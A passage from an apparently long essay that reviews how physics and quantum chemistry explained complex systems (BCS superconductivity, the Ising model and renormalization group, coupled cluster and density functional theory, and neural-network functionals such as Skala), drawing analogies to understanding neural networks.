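$$k_BT_c=1.134\,\hbar\omega_D\,e^{-1/gV},\qquad \Delta_0=2\,\hbar\omega_D\,e^{-1/gV}$$

Here $\hbar\omega_D$ is the largest energy of a lattice vibration, $g$ measures how many electron states lie near the Fermi energy, $V$ is the strength of the attraction, and $k_B$ is the constant that converts temperature to energy. Richard Feynman tried to solve the problem in the 1950s and failed because he added up corrections in powers of the interaction, and every term of such a series for $e^{-1/gV}$ is zero.

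Dividing one formula by the other removes everything particular to the metal:

$$\frac{2\Delta_0}{k_BT_c}=\frac{4}{1.134}\approx3.53$$

Experimenters can measure the gap by tunnelling, in which electrons cross a thin insulating layer into the superconductor. At very low temperatures no current flows until the voltage is high enough to supply the energy Δ. Rainer and Sauls (2018), in *Strong Coupling Theory of Superconductivity*, lecture notes dating from 1992, compare the measured ratios with BCS theory and with its extension by Gerasim Eliashberg, which takes account of the delay in the attraction:

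| Metal | Measured ratio | BCS theory | Eliashberg's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 4.61 | 3.53 | 4.50 |
| Lead | 4.50 | 3.53 | 4.47 |
| Niobium | 3.80 | 3.53 | 3.83 |
| Tin | 3.74 | 3.53 | 3.73 |
| Indium | 3.69 | 3.53 | 3.87 |
| Thallium | 3.60 | 3.53 | 3.71 |

BCS theory comes within 8% for four of the six metals without using any facts about them. The ratio for aluminium, the standard example of a weakly coupled superconductor, is slightly below 3.53, according to *Anomalous gap ratio in anisotropic superconductors* (2020). BCS theory is far off for mercury and lead, and Eliashberg's theory corrects almost all of that error. Eliashberg's theory does no better than BCS theory for indium and slightly worse for thallium.

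Eliashberg's theory needs more information about each metal, chiefly how strongly its electrons couple to vibrations of each frequency. Physicists usually extract this from tunnelling measurements on the same metal, so the theory needs independent checks. Webb and colleagues report that for lead, the extracted frequencies roughly match those of the vibrations that other experimenters measured by scattering neutrons. The theory also predicts tunnelling results at higher energies than those used to fit it.

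Rainer and Sauls suggest that superconductivity may be the best understood of all effects involving many interacting particles, but add that the theory was no help in finding materials with higher critical temperatures. One reason is that, because of the exponential, a modest error in the coupling $gV$ causes a large error in the predicted critical temperature. Aluminium's critical temperature of 1.18 K corresponds to $gV\approx0.166$, and raising $gV$ to 0.2 would nearly triple that temperature. The isotope effect also departs from the theory in some metals. It is absent in zirconium, where calculations predicted a substantial one, and in uranium it is large and runs in the opposite direction. The high-temperature superconductors found since 1986 are a separate problem.

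In his Nobel lecture, *Electron-phonon interactions and superconductivity*, Bardeen said that it would have been very difficult to derive the theory of superconductivity from quantum mechanics by pure deduction. Even if somebody had managed it, he added, nobody would have believed that the properties it described occurred in nature.

### The Ising model and order parameters

BCS theory works because each pair in effect responds to the average of very many others. Near the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism, this kind of averaging gives wrong results, so physicists needed a different method. They developed it largely by studying a model that Wilhelm Lenz proposed in 1920 and his student Ernst Ising solved in its simplest form in 1924.

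In the Ising model each atom is a tiny magnet, or spin, with the value $s=+1$ or $s=-1$, and neighbouring spins have less energy when they agree. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(K\sum_{\text{neighbours}} s_is_j\Big),\qquad K=\frac{J}{k_BT}$$

where $J$ is the strength of the interaction and $T$ the temperature. A large $K$ means a cold magnet or a strong interaction.

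Ising found that a one-dimensional chain of spins has no overall magnetisation at any temperature above zero, and he wrongly guessed that a three-dimensional block would have none either. *The Fate of Ernst Ising and the Fate of his Model* (Ising, Folk and colleagues, 2017), whose first author is Ising's son, describes how Rudolf Peierls showed in 1936 that a two-dimensional sheet does magnetise. In 1944 Lars Onsager published an exact solution for the sheet with no external magnetic field.

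Physicists describe such a change of phase with an order parameter. Each phase transition has its own, according to Kadanoff's *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009). For a magnet, it is the average spin $m$, which is zero above the critical temperature and non-zero below it. For a liquid and its vapour, it is the difference between their densities. The biophysicist William Bialek, quoted in Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks' physics roots* (2024), has asked what the order parameter would be for the abilities that emerge in neural networks.

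Landau built a general theory on the idea in 1937. A system at a fixed temperature settles where its free energy is lowest, and near the transition he wrote the free energy as

$$F=\frac{a}{2}m^2+\frac{b}{4}m^4$$

with $b$ positive and $a$ proportional to $T-T_c$. Odd powers of $m$ cannot appear, because flipping every spin leaves the energy unchanged. Above $T_c$ the minimum is at $m=0$. Below it, $m=\sqrt{-a/b}$, so the magnetisation grows as $(T_c-T)^{1/2}$. Landau had first tried an expansion like this in his failed theory of superconductivity, with the electric current in place of $m$.

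This is a mean-field theory, which replaces each spin's neighbours with their average. Such theories often describe a transition well in outline but get the details wrong. For the two-dimensional Ising model, mean-field theory puts the transition at $k_BT/J=4$, but the exact value is 2.269. For the chain, it predicts a transition that doesn't exist. Onsager and Bruria Kaufman also found that in two dimensions the magnetisation grows as $(T_c-T)^{1/8}$, which is far steeper at first than the mean-field $(T_c-T)^{1/2}$. At 1% below the critical temperature, $(1-T/T_c)^{1/8}$ is 0.56 and $(1-T/T_c)^{1/2}$ is 0.10.

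Singh (2014), in *Thermodynamical Phase transitions, the mean-field theories, and the renormalization (semi)group*, traces the failure to the correlation length, the distance over which spins influence one another. This length grows without limit as the temperature approaches $T_c$. Patches of aligned spins then exist at every size, so a spin's surroundings may differ greatly from the average.

### Summing out the small scales

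In the 1960s and 1970s, Leo Kadanoff and Kenneth Wilson developed the renormalization group, a way to handle all these sizes. A physicist sums over the finest detail, works out the rule that governs the remaining spins, and repeats the procedure on them, rather than solving for every spin at once.

The chain makes this easy to follow. Take three neighbouring spins $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$. The middle one contributes the factor $e^{Ks_2(s_1+s_3)}$, and adding its two possible values gives

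$$e^{K(s_1+s_3)}+e^{-K(s_1+s_3)}=2\cosh\big(K(s_1+s_3)\big)$$

This equals $2\cosh 2K$ when the outer spins agree and 2 when they differ. A direct link of strength $K'$ between the outer spins would give $e^{K'}$ when they agree and $e^{-K'}$ when they differ. Matching the ratios gives $e^{2K'}=\cosh 2K$, or

$$K'=\tfrac12\ln\cosh 2K$$

Summing out every second spin therefore leaves another Ising chain, with half as many spins and a weaker coupling. If $K$ starts at 1, it becomes 0.66, then 0.35, then 0.11, then 0.01. After these four steps, the remaining spins, which were 16 places apart in the original chain, are almost independent.

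Since $\cosh 2K$ is less than $e^{2K}$ for any positive $K$, the coupling shrinks every round. A very cold chain takes longer. Starting from $K=10$, the coupling is still 0.66 after 27 rounds, by which point neighboring survivors are spins that started 134 million places apart, but it then collapses toward zero in the same way. Order over unlimited distances requires an infinite $K$, which means absolute zero, so Ising's chain has no ordered phase at any temperature above that.

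A two-dimensional grid is harder, because summing out some of its spins creates new couplings between more distant ones and among groups of four. Alexander Migdal and Kadanoff found a rough shortcut. It removes half of the links, doubles the strength of the rest to compensate, and then sums out spins as in the chain. The rule becomes

$$K'=\tfrac12\ln\cosh 4K$$

Whether the coupling rises or falls now depends on its starting value. From 0.25 it falls to 0.22, 0.17 and 0.11, as in the chain. From 0.40 it rises to 0.47, 0.61 and 0.88, so the grid looks more and more ordered at larger scales. A fixed point lies between them at about 0.305, where the coupling stays the same and the grid looks alike at every scale. This fixed point is the phase transition, and it gives a critical temperature of $k_BT/J=3.28$. That estimate is still poor, but it is closer to the exact value of 2.269 than the mean-field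 value of 4 is.

The same rule also gives an exponent. Near the fixed point, each round multiplies the distance from it by 1.68 and halves the correlation length, measured in steps between surviving spins. The correlation length must therefore vary as that distance to the power $-\nu$, where $1.68^{\nu}=2$, so $\nu$ is about 1.34, compared with the exact value of 1. More careful calculations follow many couplings at once. *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory*, a review of the field, explains that an exact treatment would need infinitely many, so physicists keep the most important ones and check how much the answer changes when they add more.

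### Why fluids and magnets share exponents

Near a fixed point, most couplings fade at larger scales, so two materials with very different microscopic interactions can be governed by the same fixed point. They then have the same critical exponents, which physicists call universality. According to Ising and colleagues, the exponents depend on the number of dimensions, the symmetry of the order parameter and the range of the interactions, but not on whether the forces are magnetic or electric.

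A fluid at its critical point, where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable, behaves like the three-dimensional Ising model. If we divide the fluid into small cells, a cell that contains a molecule corresponds to an up spin and an empty cell to a down spin. In the table below, β describes how the order parameter grows below $T_c$, and γ describes how the response to a small magnetic field increases near $T_c$. δ describes how magnetisation depends on the field at $T_c$, and α describes how the heat capacity rises near $T_c$.

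| Exponent | Mean-field theory | Ising model | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| β, two dimensions | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.13 ± 0.02 (iron film) |
| γ, two dimensions | 1 | 1.75 | 1.74 ± 0.05 (iron film) |
| δ, two dimensions | 3 | 15 | 14 ± 5 (iron film) |
| β, three dimensions | 0.5 | 0.326 | 0.324 ± 0.002 and 0.341 ± 0.002 (fluids) |
| α, three dimensions | 0 | 0.110 | 0.111 ± 0.001 (fluid) |

The film was a layer of iron atoms on a tungsten crystal. The measured value of δ is only a loose test, but those of β and γ agree closely with the exact values and rule out mean-field theory. Iron's magnetic electrons move through the metal instead of staying on fixed atoms as in the model, but this difference did not detectably change the exponents.

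The fluid measurements come from *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems*. Its two values for β differ by several times their stated errors, so at least one experiment was less precise than reported, but both values are far from 0.5. The paper also reports substantial agreement among fluids, liquid mixtures, and magnets whose spins point along a single axis. In 1962, Peter Heller and George Benedek found that β was about one third in one such magnet, manganese fluoride.

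None of this required an exact solution in three dimensions, which nobody had found when Ising and colleagues wrote in 2017. The theoretical values come from approximations that converge on the same numbers.

Universality covers only some of a material's properties. The theory of exponents cannot predict the temperature at which water reaches its critical point (647 K) or iron loses its magnetism (1,043 K). Similarly, John Hopfield, whose 1982 model of memory brought many physicists into neural network research, pointed out that all materials carry sound waves, whatever the forces between their atoms, but the speed of sound in each material still depends on those forces.

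### What made these successes possible

Norton would ask which facts about metals and magnets physicists relied on. Five stand out, though not every success needed all of them.

Physicists needed to track only a few quantities because the parts were identical. All electrons are the same, and all links in Ising's chain have the same strength, so one number describes the whole chain and one formula updates it. If the links had different strengths, the new link would satisfy $\tanh K'=\tanh K_1\tanh K_2$, and a physicist would have to keep track of each link. This is tedious in a chain, but in three dimensions, links that differ at random in sign produce a spin glass, which is much harder to analyze.

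When interactions are local, physicists can sum out a spin by looking only at its neighbours. Range also affects which phases exist, and a chain of spins does have an ordered phase if the interaction falls off slowly enough with distance. A theory can also succeed when interactions aren't local. Each of Schrieffer's pair states interacts with so many others that only their average matters. Intermediate cases are harder, because each part has too many influences to list individually but not enough to replace with an average.

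Symmetry allowed theorists to rule out some terms before calculating anything, such as the odd powers in Landau's free energy. It also places a magnet and a fluid in the same class, and it gives the order parameter its meaning, since a non-zero $m$ shows that more spins point in one of two equivalent directions than in the other.

In superconductors, a separation of scales let physicists isolate the small effect they were studying. Rainer and Sauls put typical superconducting energies at $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-2}$ electronvolts and typical electron energies at 1 to 10 electronvolts. Everything that happens at the higher energies enters the theory through a few parameters, which physicists can measure even when they cannot calculate them. Critical points have no such separation, because fluctuations of every size matter there. Physicists can still analyze them with the renormalization group, because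 the same rule applies at each scale and they can repeat a step once they have worked it out.

Repeatable experiments eliminated wrong theories and showed theorists where to look. Kamerlingh Onnes refuted a theory of Einstein's with a piece of lead and a piece of tin, and Meissner and Ochsenfeld's result showed that theorists had been asking the wrong question. In 1950 the two groups working on mercury could change the mass of its atoms without changing their chemistry. They independently found the same effect, because pure mercury is the same in every laboratory.

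## How quantum chemistry worked around equations it could not solve

In April 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that all the laws behind "a large part of physics and the whole of chemistry" were now known, but that applying them exactly led to "equations much too complicated to be soluble". In his next sentence, which *Recent Advances in Cartesian-Grid DFT in Atoms and Molecules* reproduces, he called for approximate methods that would explain the main features of complex atomic systems without too much computation.

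Chemists were then in nearly the same position as someone who has all of a neural network's weights. They were worse off in that nobody could solve Schrödinger's equation for a sizeable molecule, whereas a developer can run a network.

### Counting the arrangements

To solve the equation on a computer, a chemist first chooses a set of spin orbitals. Each is a pattern in space that an electron can occupy, together with one of two directions of spin, and holds at most one electron. An arrangement is a choice of which spin orbitals to fill. With 50 electrons and 100 spin orbitals, the number of arrangements is

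$$\binom{100}{50}=\frac{100!}{50!\,50!}\approx1.0\times10^{29}$$

The exact wavefunction has a separate coefficient for every arrangement of the electrons among the spin orbitals. Ten electrons in 20 spin orbitals have 184,756 arrangements, and 20 electrons in 40 have 138 billion. Fifty electrons in 100 spin orbitals have $1.6\times10^{28}$, even when half the electrons are required to have each spin. Toluene, a common paint thinner, has 50 electrons, and an accurate calculation would need many more than 100 spin orbitals.

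Full configuration interaction is the calculation that includes every arrangement of the electrons. *Breaking the Quadrillion Determinant Barrier in Numerically Exact Configuration Interaction* (2025) reports the largest one up to that time, with just over $10^{15}$ arrangements. It was for a single magnesium atom, which has 12 electrons, and took 1,500 computer nodes more than eight hours. The number of arrangements for 50 electrons is a hundred trillion times larger.

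Propane's electrons can be arranged in $1.3\times10^{12}$ ways in the smallest usable set of orbitals, but Loos, Damour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Go Green* that only a tiny fraction of these arrangements contribute significantly to the energy. A program that searches for the important ones gets almost the exact answer with a fraction of the computation. This only postpones the problem, because the number of important arrangements also rises steeply with the size of the molecule.

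To rely on an approximation, chemists usually want its error to be below about 1 kcal/mol, roughly 1% of the energy that holds a hydrogen molecule together. This target, called "chemical accuracy", is strict because reaction rates depend exponentially on energy. At room temperature, an error of 1 kcal/mol in the barrier to a reaction changes the predicted rate by a factor of about five, and an error of 5 kcal/mol changes it by a factor of more than 4,000.

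### The hydrogen molecule

Walter Heitler and Fritz London made the first successful attack on the chemical bond in 1927. They started from two separate hydrogen atoms, A and B, and wrote the wavefunction of the molecule as

$$\Psi\propto\varphi_A(1)\,\varphi_B(2)+\varphi_B(1)\,\varphi_A(2)$$

Here $\varphi_A(1)$ means that electron 1 surrounds nucleus A as it would in a lone atom. The second term swaps the electrons, because they are identical and the wavefunction has to treat both possibilities alike. With a plus sign between the terms, the two electrons must have opposite spins and the atoms attract, while with a minus sign the spins are parallel and the atoms repel. Chemists had already noticed that a bond normally consists of a pair of electrons, and this explained why.

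Heitler and London left out the change in the atoms' shape as they approach each other and the chance that both electrons are on the same atom at once. In his *Nobel Lecture* for the 1998 chemistry prize, Kohn (1999) compares their result with later ones. The last column of the table gives the errors in binding energy, converted to kcal/mol.

| Calculation | Bond length (Å) | Binding energy (eV) | Error (kcal/mol) |
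|---|---|---|---|
| Heitler and London, 1927 | 0.87 | 3.14 | 37 |
| Mulliken, 1928 | 0.76 | 2.65 | 48 |
| Hartree–Fock | 0.74 | 3.63 | 26 |
| James and Coolidge, 1933 | 0.740 | 4.70 | 1 |
| Experiment | 0.740 | 4.75 | |

Heitler and London's method is hard to extend to larger molecules because the wavefunction has to combine the many ways to pair up the electrons. The six electrons that circulate around a benzene ring have five independent pairings, but 50 electrons have nearly five trillion.

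Robert Mulliken instead put both electrons in one orbital that spreads over the whole molecule. The method of Douglas Hartree and Vladimir Fock finds the best orbitals of this kind for any number of electrons. It treats each electron as moving in the average field of the others, solves for the orbitals, recalculates the average from them, and repeats until nothing changes. This is a mean-field theory, like Landau's theory of magnets. The amount of computation grows as the fourth power of the number of orbitals, $N^4$, because the repulsion between two clouds of charge involves two orbitals for each cloud. Doubling the size of a molecule multiplies the computation by 16.

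The average field leaves out the way electrons avoid one another, which chemists call correlation. *The Electronic Structure of the Hydrogen Molecule* explains that in a Hartree–Fock calculation two electrons with the same spin are never at the same point, but two with opposite spins can be. The resulting error is a small fraction of the total energy but very large by chemical standards. For a neon atom, Hartree–Fock gives about 99.7% of the energy, and the missing 0.3% is about 245 kcal/mol. Much of the error cancels when chemists subtract one molecule's energy from another's, but the hydrogen molecule shows that too much remains.

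Hubert James and Albert Coolidge calculated the binding energy of the hydrogen molecule to within about 1 kcal/mol of the measured value, using a formula that included the distance between the two electrons and up to 13 adjustable numbers. Their approach works because the molecule has only two electrons.

### Coupled cluster theory

Coupled cluster theory, which Jiří Čížek brought from nuclear physics into chemistry in 1966, adds correlation to a Hartree–Fock calculation. It writes the wavefunction as

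$$\Psi=e^{T}\Psi_0$$

where $\Psi_0$ is the Hartree–Fock state and $T$ moves electrons from filled orbitals to empty ones.

Two hydrogen molecules, A and B, placed far apart show what the exponential is for. Suppose that each is mostly in its Hartree–Fock state but has a small amplitude $t$ for a state in which both of its electrons have jumped to a higher orbital. Call these jumps $D_A$ and $D_B$. Since the molecules don't affect each other, the state of the pair is the product of the two separate states:

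$$(1+tD_A)(1+tD_B)\Psi_0=(1+tD_A+tD_B+t^2D_AD_B)\Psi_0$$

In the last term, four electrons have jumped at once. A method that lists arrangements and stops at two displaced electrons will miss this term, and the error grows with every molecule added. With $T=tD_A+tD_B$, the exponential produces the term automatically. The same jump cannot happen twice, so the squares of $D_A$ and $D_B$ vanish and $T^2/2$ equals $t^2D_AD_B$. For a hundred separate molecules, a full list would need $2^{100}$ coefficients, and the single number $t$ fixes all of them. *Linear-Scaling Local Natural Orbital-Based Full Triples Treatment in Coupled-Cluster Theory* gives this as the exponential's advantage over a shortened list of arrangements.

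The theory treats groups of electrons as independent by default and adds new numbers only for groups whose members influence one another. ARC's heuristic arguments follow a similar rule. Chemists can also improve the calculation by including progressively larger groups, until it reaches the exact answer for the chosen orbitals.

The standard version, CCSD(T), treats pairs of electrons in full, estimates the effect of triples, and includes larger groups only as products of smaller ones. For well-behaved molecules it typically comes within about 1 kcal/mol of experiment, but it can fail for strongly correlated molecules, in which no single Hartree–Fock state is a good starting point. The computation required grows as $N^7$, where $N$ is the size of the molecule, so a molecule twice as large takes 128 times as much work.

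### Kohn's case against the wavefunction

Walter Kohn thought that methods of this kind were nearing their limit because of what he called an "exponential wall". Describing a wavefunction with $p$ numbers for each coordinate takes $p^{3N}$ numbers for $N$ electrons, since each electron has three coordinates. Even with $p=3$, which is very coarse, 100 electrons need $3^{300}$, or about $10^{143}$, numbers. A computer that could optimise a billion numbers could handle only six electrons.

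Kohn argued that for more than about 1,000 electrons the wavefunction is "not a legitimate scientific concept". He considered a concept legitimate only if someone could calculate it accurately and record the result. He imagined a collection of separate ten-electron molecules and supposed that chemists could calculate each molecule's wavefunction with an overlap of 0.99 with the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap for the whole collection is the product of the individual overlaps. For 100 molecules, or 1,000 electrons, it is $0.99^{100}$, or 0.37. For 10,000 electrons it is about 0.00004, so the calculated wavefunction barely resembles the true one. By Kohn's estimate, recording the wavefunction for 1,000 electrons would take about $10^{1500}$ bits, while the accessible universe contains only about $10^{80}$ protons and neutrons.

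Kohn saw a gap in his argument. A wavefunction that fails his test badly can still give accurate values for quantities chemists care about, such as the energy, because these depend on only a few variables at a time. Schrieffer's state for a superconductor is presumably an example, since it describes an astronomical number of electrons and gives the right energy gap. Kohn said that it would take much more thought to work out which wavefunctions that fail the test are still useful.

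Chemists have since made more progress than he expected. In 1999 he put the limit for accurate wavefunction methods at about ten atoms, give or take a factor of two, and predicted that further work would raise it only modestly. But an electron is correlated mostly with its near neighbours, and programs that take advantage of this can do coupled cluster calculations with an amount of computation roughly proportional to the size of the molecule. In 2013 one group completed such a calculation for crambin, a protein of more than 600 atoms. The exponential wall still prevents chemists from calculating every coefficient, but it is much less of an obstacle to calculating the energy of a molecule whose electrons interact mostly at short range.

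### Replacing the wavefunction with the density

Kohn's own approach was to work with the electron density $n(\mathbf r)$, which gives the amount of electronic charge at each point in space, instead of the wavefunction. On a grid with 100 points along each axis, the density takes a million numbers however many electrons there are, while the wavefunction of $N$ electrons takes a million to the power $N$.

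Llewellyn Thomas and Enrico Fermi had built a theory based on electron density in the late 1920s, but it was so crude that its atoms could not bind into molecules. In the autumn of 1963, Kohn was in Paris thinking about alloys of copper and zinc when he began to wonder whether an exact theory based on the density could exist. According to Zangwill's *The education of Walter Kohn and the creation of density functional theory* (2014), physicists had assumed that only the wavefunction contained all the information about a system.

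Kohn and Pierre Hohenberg proved in 1964 that the density of the lowest-energy state contains it too. Their proof takes a few lines. The electrons in a molecule feel a potential $v(\mathbf r)$ from the nuclei. Suppose that two different potentials, $v_1$ and $v_2$, led to the same density $n$, with lowest energies $E_1$ and $E_2$. The true lowest-energy state of the first system has less energy than any other state would have there, including the one borrowed from the second system. This gives

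$$E_1<E_2+\int(v_1-v_2)\,n\,d\mathbf r$$

The same reasoning with the systems exchanged gives

$$E_2<E_1+\int(v_2-v_1)\,n\,d\mathbf r$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $E_1+E_2<E_1+E_2$, which is impossible. So only one potential fits a given density. The density therefore determines the positions and charges of the nuclei, which fix the Schrödinger equation and everything that follows from it.

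It also follows that a chemist can find the lowest energy by varying the density alone:

$$E=\min_n\Big\{\int v\,n\,d\mathbf r+F[n]\Big\}$$

The functional $F$ is a rule that takes a whole density and returns one number, the energy of the electrons' motion and mutual repulsion. It doesn't depend on the nuclei, so the same $F$ applies to water, benzene and steel. Chemists therefore needed only this one rule instead of a new wavefunction for each molecule.

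The theorem proves that the rule exists but gives no practical way to calculate it. Kohn concedes that the definition of $F$ still requires a search over wavefunctions of $3N$ variables, and computer scientists have since proved that evaluating $F$ exactly is intractable in the worst case. In the terms used for neural networks, Hohenberg and Kohn established a result in principle, and its practical value depended on finding a good approximation to $F$.

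Kohn and Lu Sham found one in 1965. Thomas and Fermi's largest error had been in the energy of motion, which is very hard to read off from a density but easy to calculate from orbitals. Kohn and Sham therefore imagined electrons that do not repel one another but have the same density as the real ones, and gave these imaginary electrons orbitals. They then divided up the rule as

$$F[n]=T_s[n]+\frac12\iint\frac{n(\mathbf r)\,n(\mathbf r')}{|\mathbf r-\mathbf r'|}\,d\mathbf r\,d\mathbf r'+E_{xc}[n]$$

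The first term is the kinetic energy of the imaginary electrons, and the second is the ordinary electrical repulsion of a cloud of charge. Chemists can calculate both. Everything else goes into $E_{xc}$, the exchange-correlation energy, which is fairly small. A program guesses a density, calculates the potential it produces, solves for one electron at a time in that potential, adds up the electrons' contributions to get a new density, and repeats until the density stops changing. The amount of computation grows roughly as $N^3$.

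For $E_{xc}$, Kohn and Sham treated each small region of a molecule as if it were part of a uniform gas of electrons with the same density. They had reason to expect this to work only where the density varies slowly, which it does not do in atoms. Yet the approximation typically got bond lengths right to about 1% and the energies needed to pull molecules apart right to 10–20%. It worked partly because it correctly captures the fact that each electron pushes away exactly one electron's worth of charge, as in a uniform gas. It was also lucky, because it overestimates the correlation energy by up to a factor of two, and an error in the exchange energy partly cancels this. Kohn also pointed to what he called nearsightedness, meaning that what happens at one point depends mainly on the electrons near it.

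For the hydrogen molecule, 10–20% would be 11 to 22 kcal/mol. Since 1965, chemists have designed better formulas. Some add the slope of the density at each point. Others, called hybrids, mix in exchange energy from Hartree–Fock theory, which accounts for distant electrons but makes the amount of computation grow as $N^4$. There are now hundreds of formulas, and users often choose between them by checking which did best on similar molecules. Average errors on broad tests range from about 4 kcal/mol for the formulas that need less computation to just under 2 for the best hybrids. These errors are still too large for chemical accuracy, but they are small enough that density functional theory has become the most widely used method in the field, with calculations on thousands of atoms.

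### Numbers and insight

Textbooks still use Heitler and London's calculation to explain the chemical bond, even though it gets the bond energy wrong by a third. James and Coolidge's calculation is almost exactly right, but hardly anyone uses its 13 numbers to reason about molecules.

Some of chemistry's most useful theories are less accurate still. Erich Hückel's theory of 1931 describes the electrons that circulate around a ring of carbon atoms and ignores the repulsion between them. An electron on a single atom has energy $\alpha$, and a negative number $\beta$, which chemists take from experiment, describes its tendency to hop to a neighbouring atom. In a ring of $n$ atoms the allowed energies are

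$$E_k=\alpha+2\beta\cos\frac{2\pi k}{n},\qquad k=0,1,\dots,n-1$$

There is one lowest level, and the levels above it come in pairs. Each level holds two electrons, so a ring has a filled set of levels when it has 2, 6 or 10 electrons. Benzene has six, with a total energy of $6\alpha+8\beta$. Three separate double bonds would have $6\alpha+6\beta$, so closing the ring makes the molecule more stable by $2\beta$. Cyclobutadiene has four electrons in a ring of four atoms, and its energy is $4\alpha+4\beta$, the same as that of two separate double bonds. Experiments agree that benzene is very stable, while cyclobutadiene is so reactive that chemists struggle to keep any. A student can do this calculation on paper, even for a ring that nobody has made.

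Roald Hoffmann, who shared the 1981 Nobel Prize in chemistry for theories of how reactions proceed, has written with the theoretical chemist Jean-Paul Malrieu about the difference between simulation and understanding. Their *Simulation vs. Understanding* takes up the mathematician René Thom's phrase "To predict is not to explain" and closely connects explaining with teaching. They wrote in a later essay that its title, *The Best Numbers Are in Sight. But Understanding?*, expressed their scepticism.

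The crambin calculation supports their worry. It was run to test whether the program would finish, and nobody learned anything about crambin from it. But large calculations can also correct what chemists think they understand. Kohn gives the example of a crystal in which strontium atoms sit inside cages of gallium and germanium. Chemists expected the strontium to give electrons to the cages. Density functional calculations showed that it stays almost neutral and that current flows through the cages, so the rattling strontium obstructs heat but hardly disturbs the current. This explains why the material is good at turning heat into electricity, and it suggested which similar compounds might do better. In the last part of their essay, Hoffmann and Malrieu themselves describe computation and theory as deeply intertwined.

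Simple concepts can mislead, too. In 1962 Klaus Ruedenberg analysed the energies of the chemical bond in detail and argued that it forms mainly because an electron has less kinetic energy when it can move around two nuclei. The usual explanation is that electrons gather between the nuclei and hold them together by electrical attraction. A chemist could have used that explanation successfully for years without discovering that it was doubtful.

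Quantum chemistry has therefore succeeded in two ways, usually through different methods. Coupled cluster theory lets chemists derive a molecule's energy from its parts and estimate how much accuracy each further step should add, which is close to what ARC wants for neural networks. Hückel's theory gives chemists an intuitive understanding of molecules. Chemists have not had to choose between these two kinds of success, but achieving one has never guaranteed the other.

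### Functionals that are neural networks

Since 2025, neural networks have given chemists better values of $E_{xc}$ than the best hand-made formulas. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, describe Skala, a network they built at Microsoft. Skala supplies only the unknown term and leaves the rest of the Kohn–Sham calculation unchanged. It has 385,217 parameters, which is tiny by the standards of language models. It reads simple local quantities, such as the density and its slope, at each point of a grid, and passes information between the grid points around each atom. Its makers trained version 1.1 on about 400,000 energy differences, most of them calculated at the level of CCSD(T).

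Skala's average error in the energy needed to separate a molecule into atoms is 0.92 kcal/mol on a standard set of small molecules, excluding 17 with strongly correlated electrons, and 1.23 kcal/mol with those included. Its computation still scales as $N^3$, like that of the faster formulas. Removing the part of the network that passes information between points roughly doubles the error on a broader test, so Skala has evidently learned something about distant electrons that chemists previously had to take from Hartree–Fock theory.

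In *ROSE*, Kulaev, Ryabov and colleagues (2026) present a rival network that takes as input a description of how the occupied orbitals connect different parts of the molecule. They accept that the density determines everything, but argue that exchange is much easier to work out from this richer input. They compared ROSE with Skala and with hand-made formulas on GMTKN55, a collection of 55 sets of test problems with mostly calculated reference values, and on four sets of experimental measurements. The errors are in kcal/mol.

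| Functional | Type | GMTKN55 | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| revPBE | hand-made, local | 3.73 | 6.19 |
| B3LYP | hand-made hybrid | 2.90 | 3.50 |
| M06-2X | hand-made hybrid | 2.10 | 2.21 |
| ωB97M-V | hand-made hybrid | 1.78 | 2.23 |
| Skala 1.1 | neural network | 1.18 | 2.30 |
| ROSE | neural network | 1.37 | 1.98 |

Skala clearly leads on the calculated values, but on the experimental ones it does slightly worse than two hand-made hybrids. This is mainly because it makes large errors in the energy needed to remove an electron. ROSE does best there by a modest margin, although about 14% of the GMTKN55 problems also appeared in its training data. Outsiders cannot easily investigate the source of Skala's accuracy because about two-thirds of its training reactions are not public.

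Luise and colleagues checked whether the predictions of their network, Skala, follow a known physical rule. Electrons move faster when they avoid one another, so this avoidance, called correlation, must add to their kinetic energy. The researchers did not build the rule into Skala. When they trained it only on the energies needed to take molecules apart, its predictions mostly violated the rule. When they trained it on the full data, its predictions satisfied the rule for the atoms they tested. This is encouraging evidence that the network has learned something real, but the test covers only its outputs and doesn't show how it computes them.

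Greater accuracy also meant less generality. Abdallah, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces*, object that Skala needs to know where the atoms are, whereas the exact rule of Hohenberg and Kohn depends on the density alone. Their further claim that Skala abandons exact physical constraints is too strong, because its makers built in several. Their own functional, CIDER26SS, learns from data with a statistical method instead of a neural network, and its inputs are designed to respect known physical laws. They tested it on an old puzzle about where carbon monoxide sits on platinum. In experiments the molecule sits on top of a platinum atom, but standard formulas put it in the hollows between atoms. CIDER26SS gives the right position even when trained without any data on solid platinum or its surfaces. On molecules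 it is less accurate than Skala.

E, Han and Zhang (2021), in *Machine-learning-assisted modeling*, anticipated the complaint that such models explain nothing. They listed physical meaning among the properties of a good model and thought that learned models could have it. They argued that a learned function inside a physical theory is not so different from the table where engineers look up a gas's pressure when they solve the equations for its flow. But an engineer can plot that table, because it depends on only two variables, whereas nobody can plot Skala's function, which depends on the density all around each atom. A chemist can still inspect the calculated density to see where the electrons have gone, but would have to explain a neural network to learn why Skala gives that density one energy and not another.

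## What the record leaves out: stalled problems, proven limits and selection

The first premise of the track-record argument is that science has repeatedly explained complex systems that looked hopeless. Lead, iron and benzene support it, but people remember those cases partly because the explanations worked. Physicists and chemists have spent decades studying other systems whose microscopic law they knew, and they still disagree about why some of them behave as they do. Mathematicians have shown that certain general questions about matter probably cannot be answered efficiently, and have proved that no method can answer at least one of them in every case.

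### High-temperature superconductors

In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller of IBM found a ceramic containing copper and oxygen that superconducts at 30 K. Other researchers soon found related materials, called cuprates, that superconduct above 130 K. The atomic vibrations that pair electrons in lead seem too weak to pair them at such temperatures.

Physicists agree that electrons in cuprates form pairs, as they do in lead, but in a d-wave pattern, which means the pairing is strong along some directions in the crystal and vanishes along others. They also agree that superconductivity appears when chemists weaken a magnetic phase by adding or removing electrons. They disagree about what binds the pairs.

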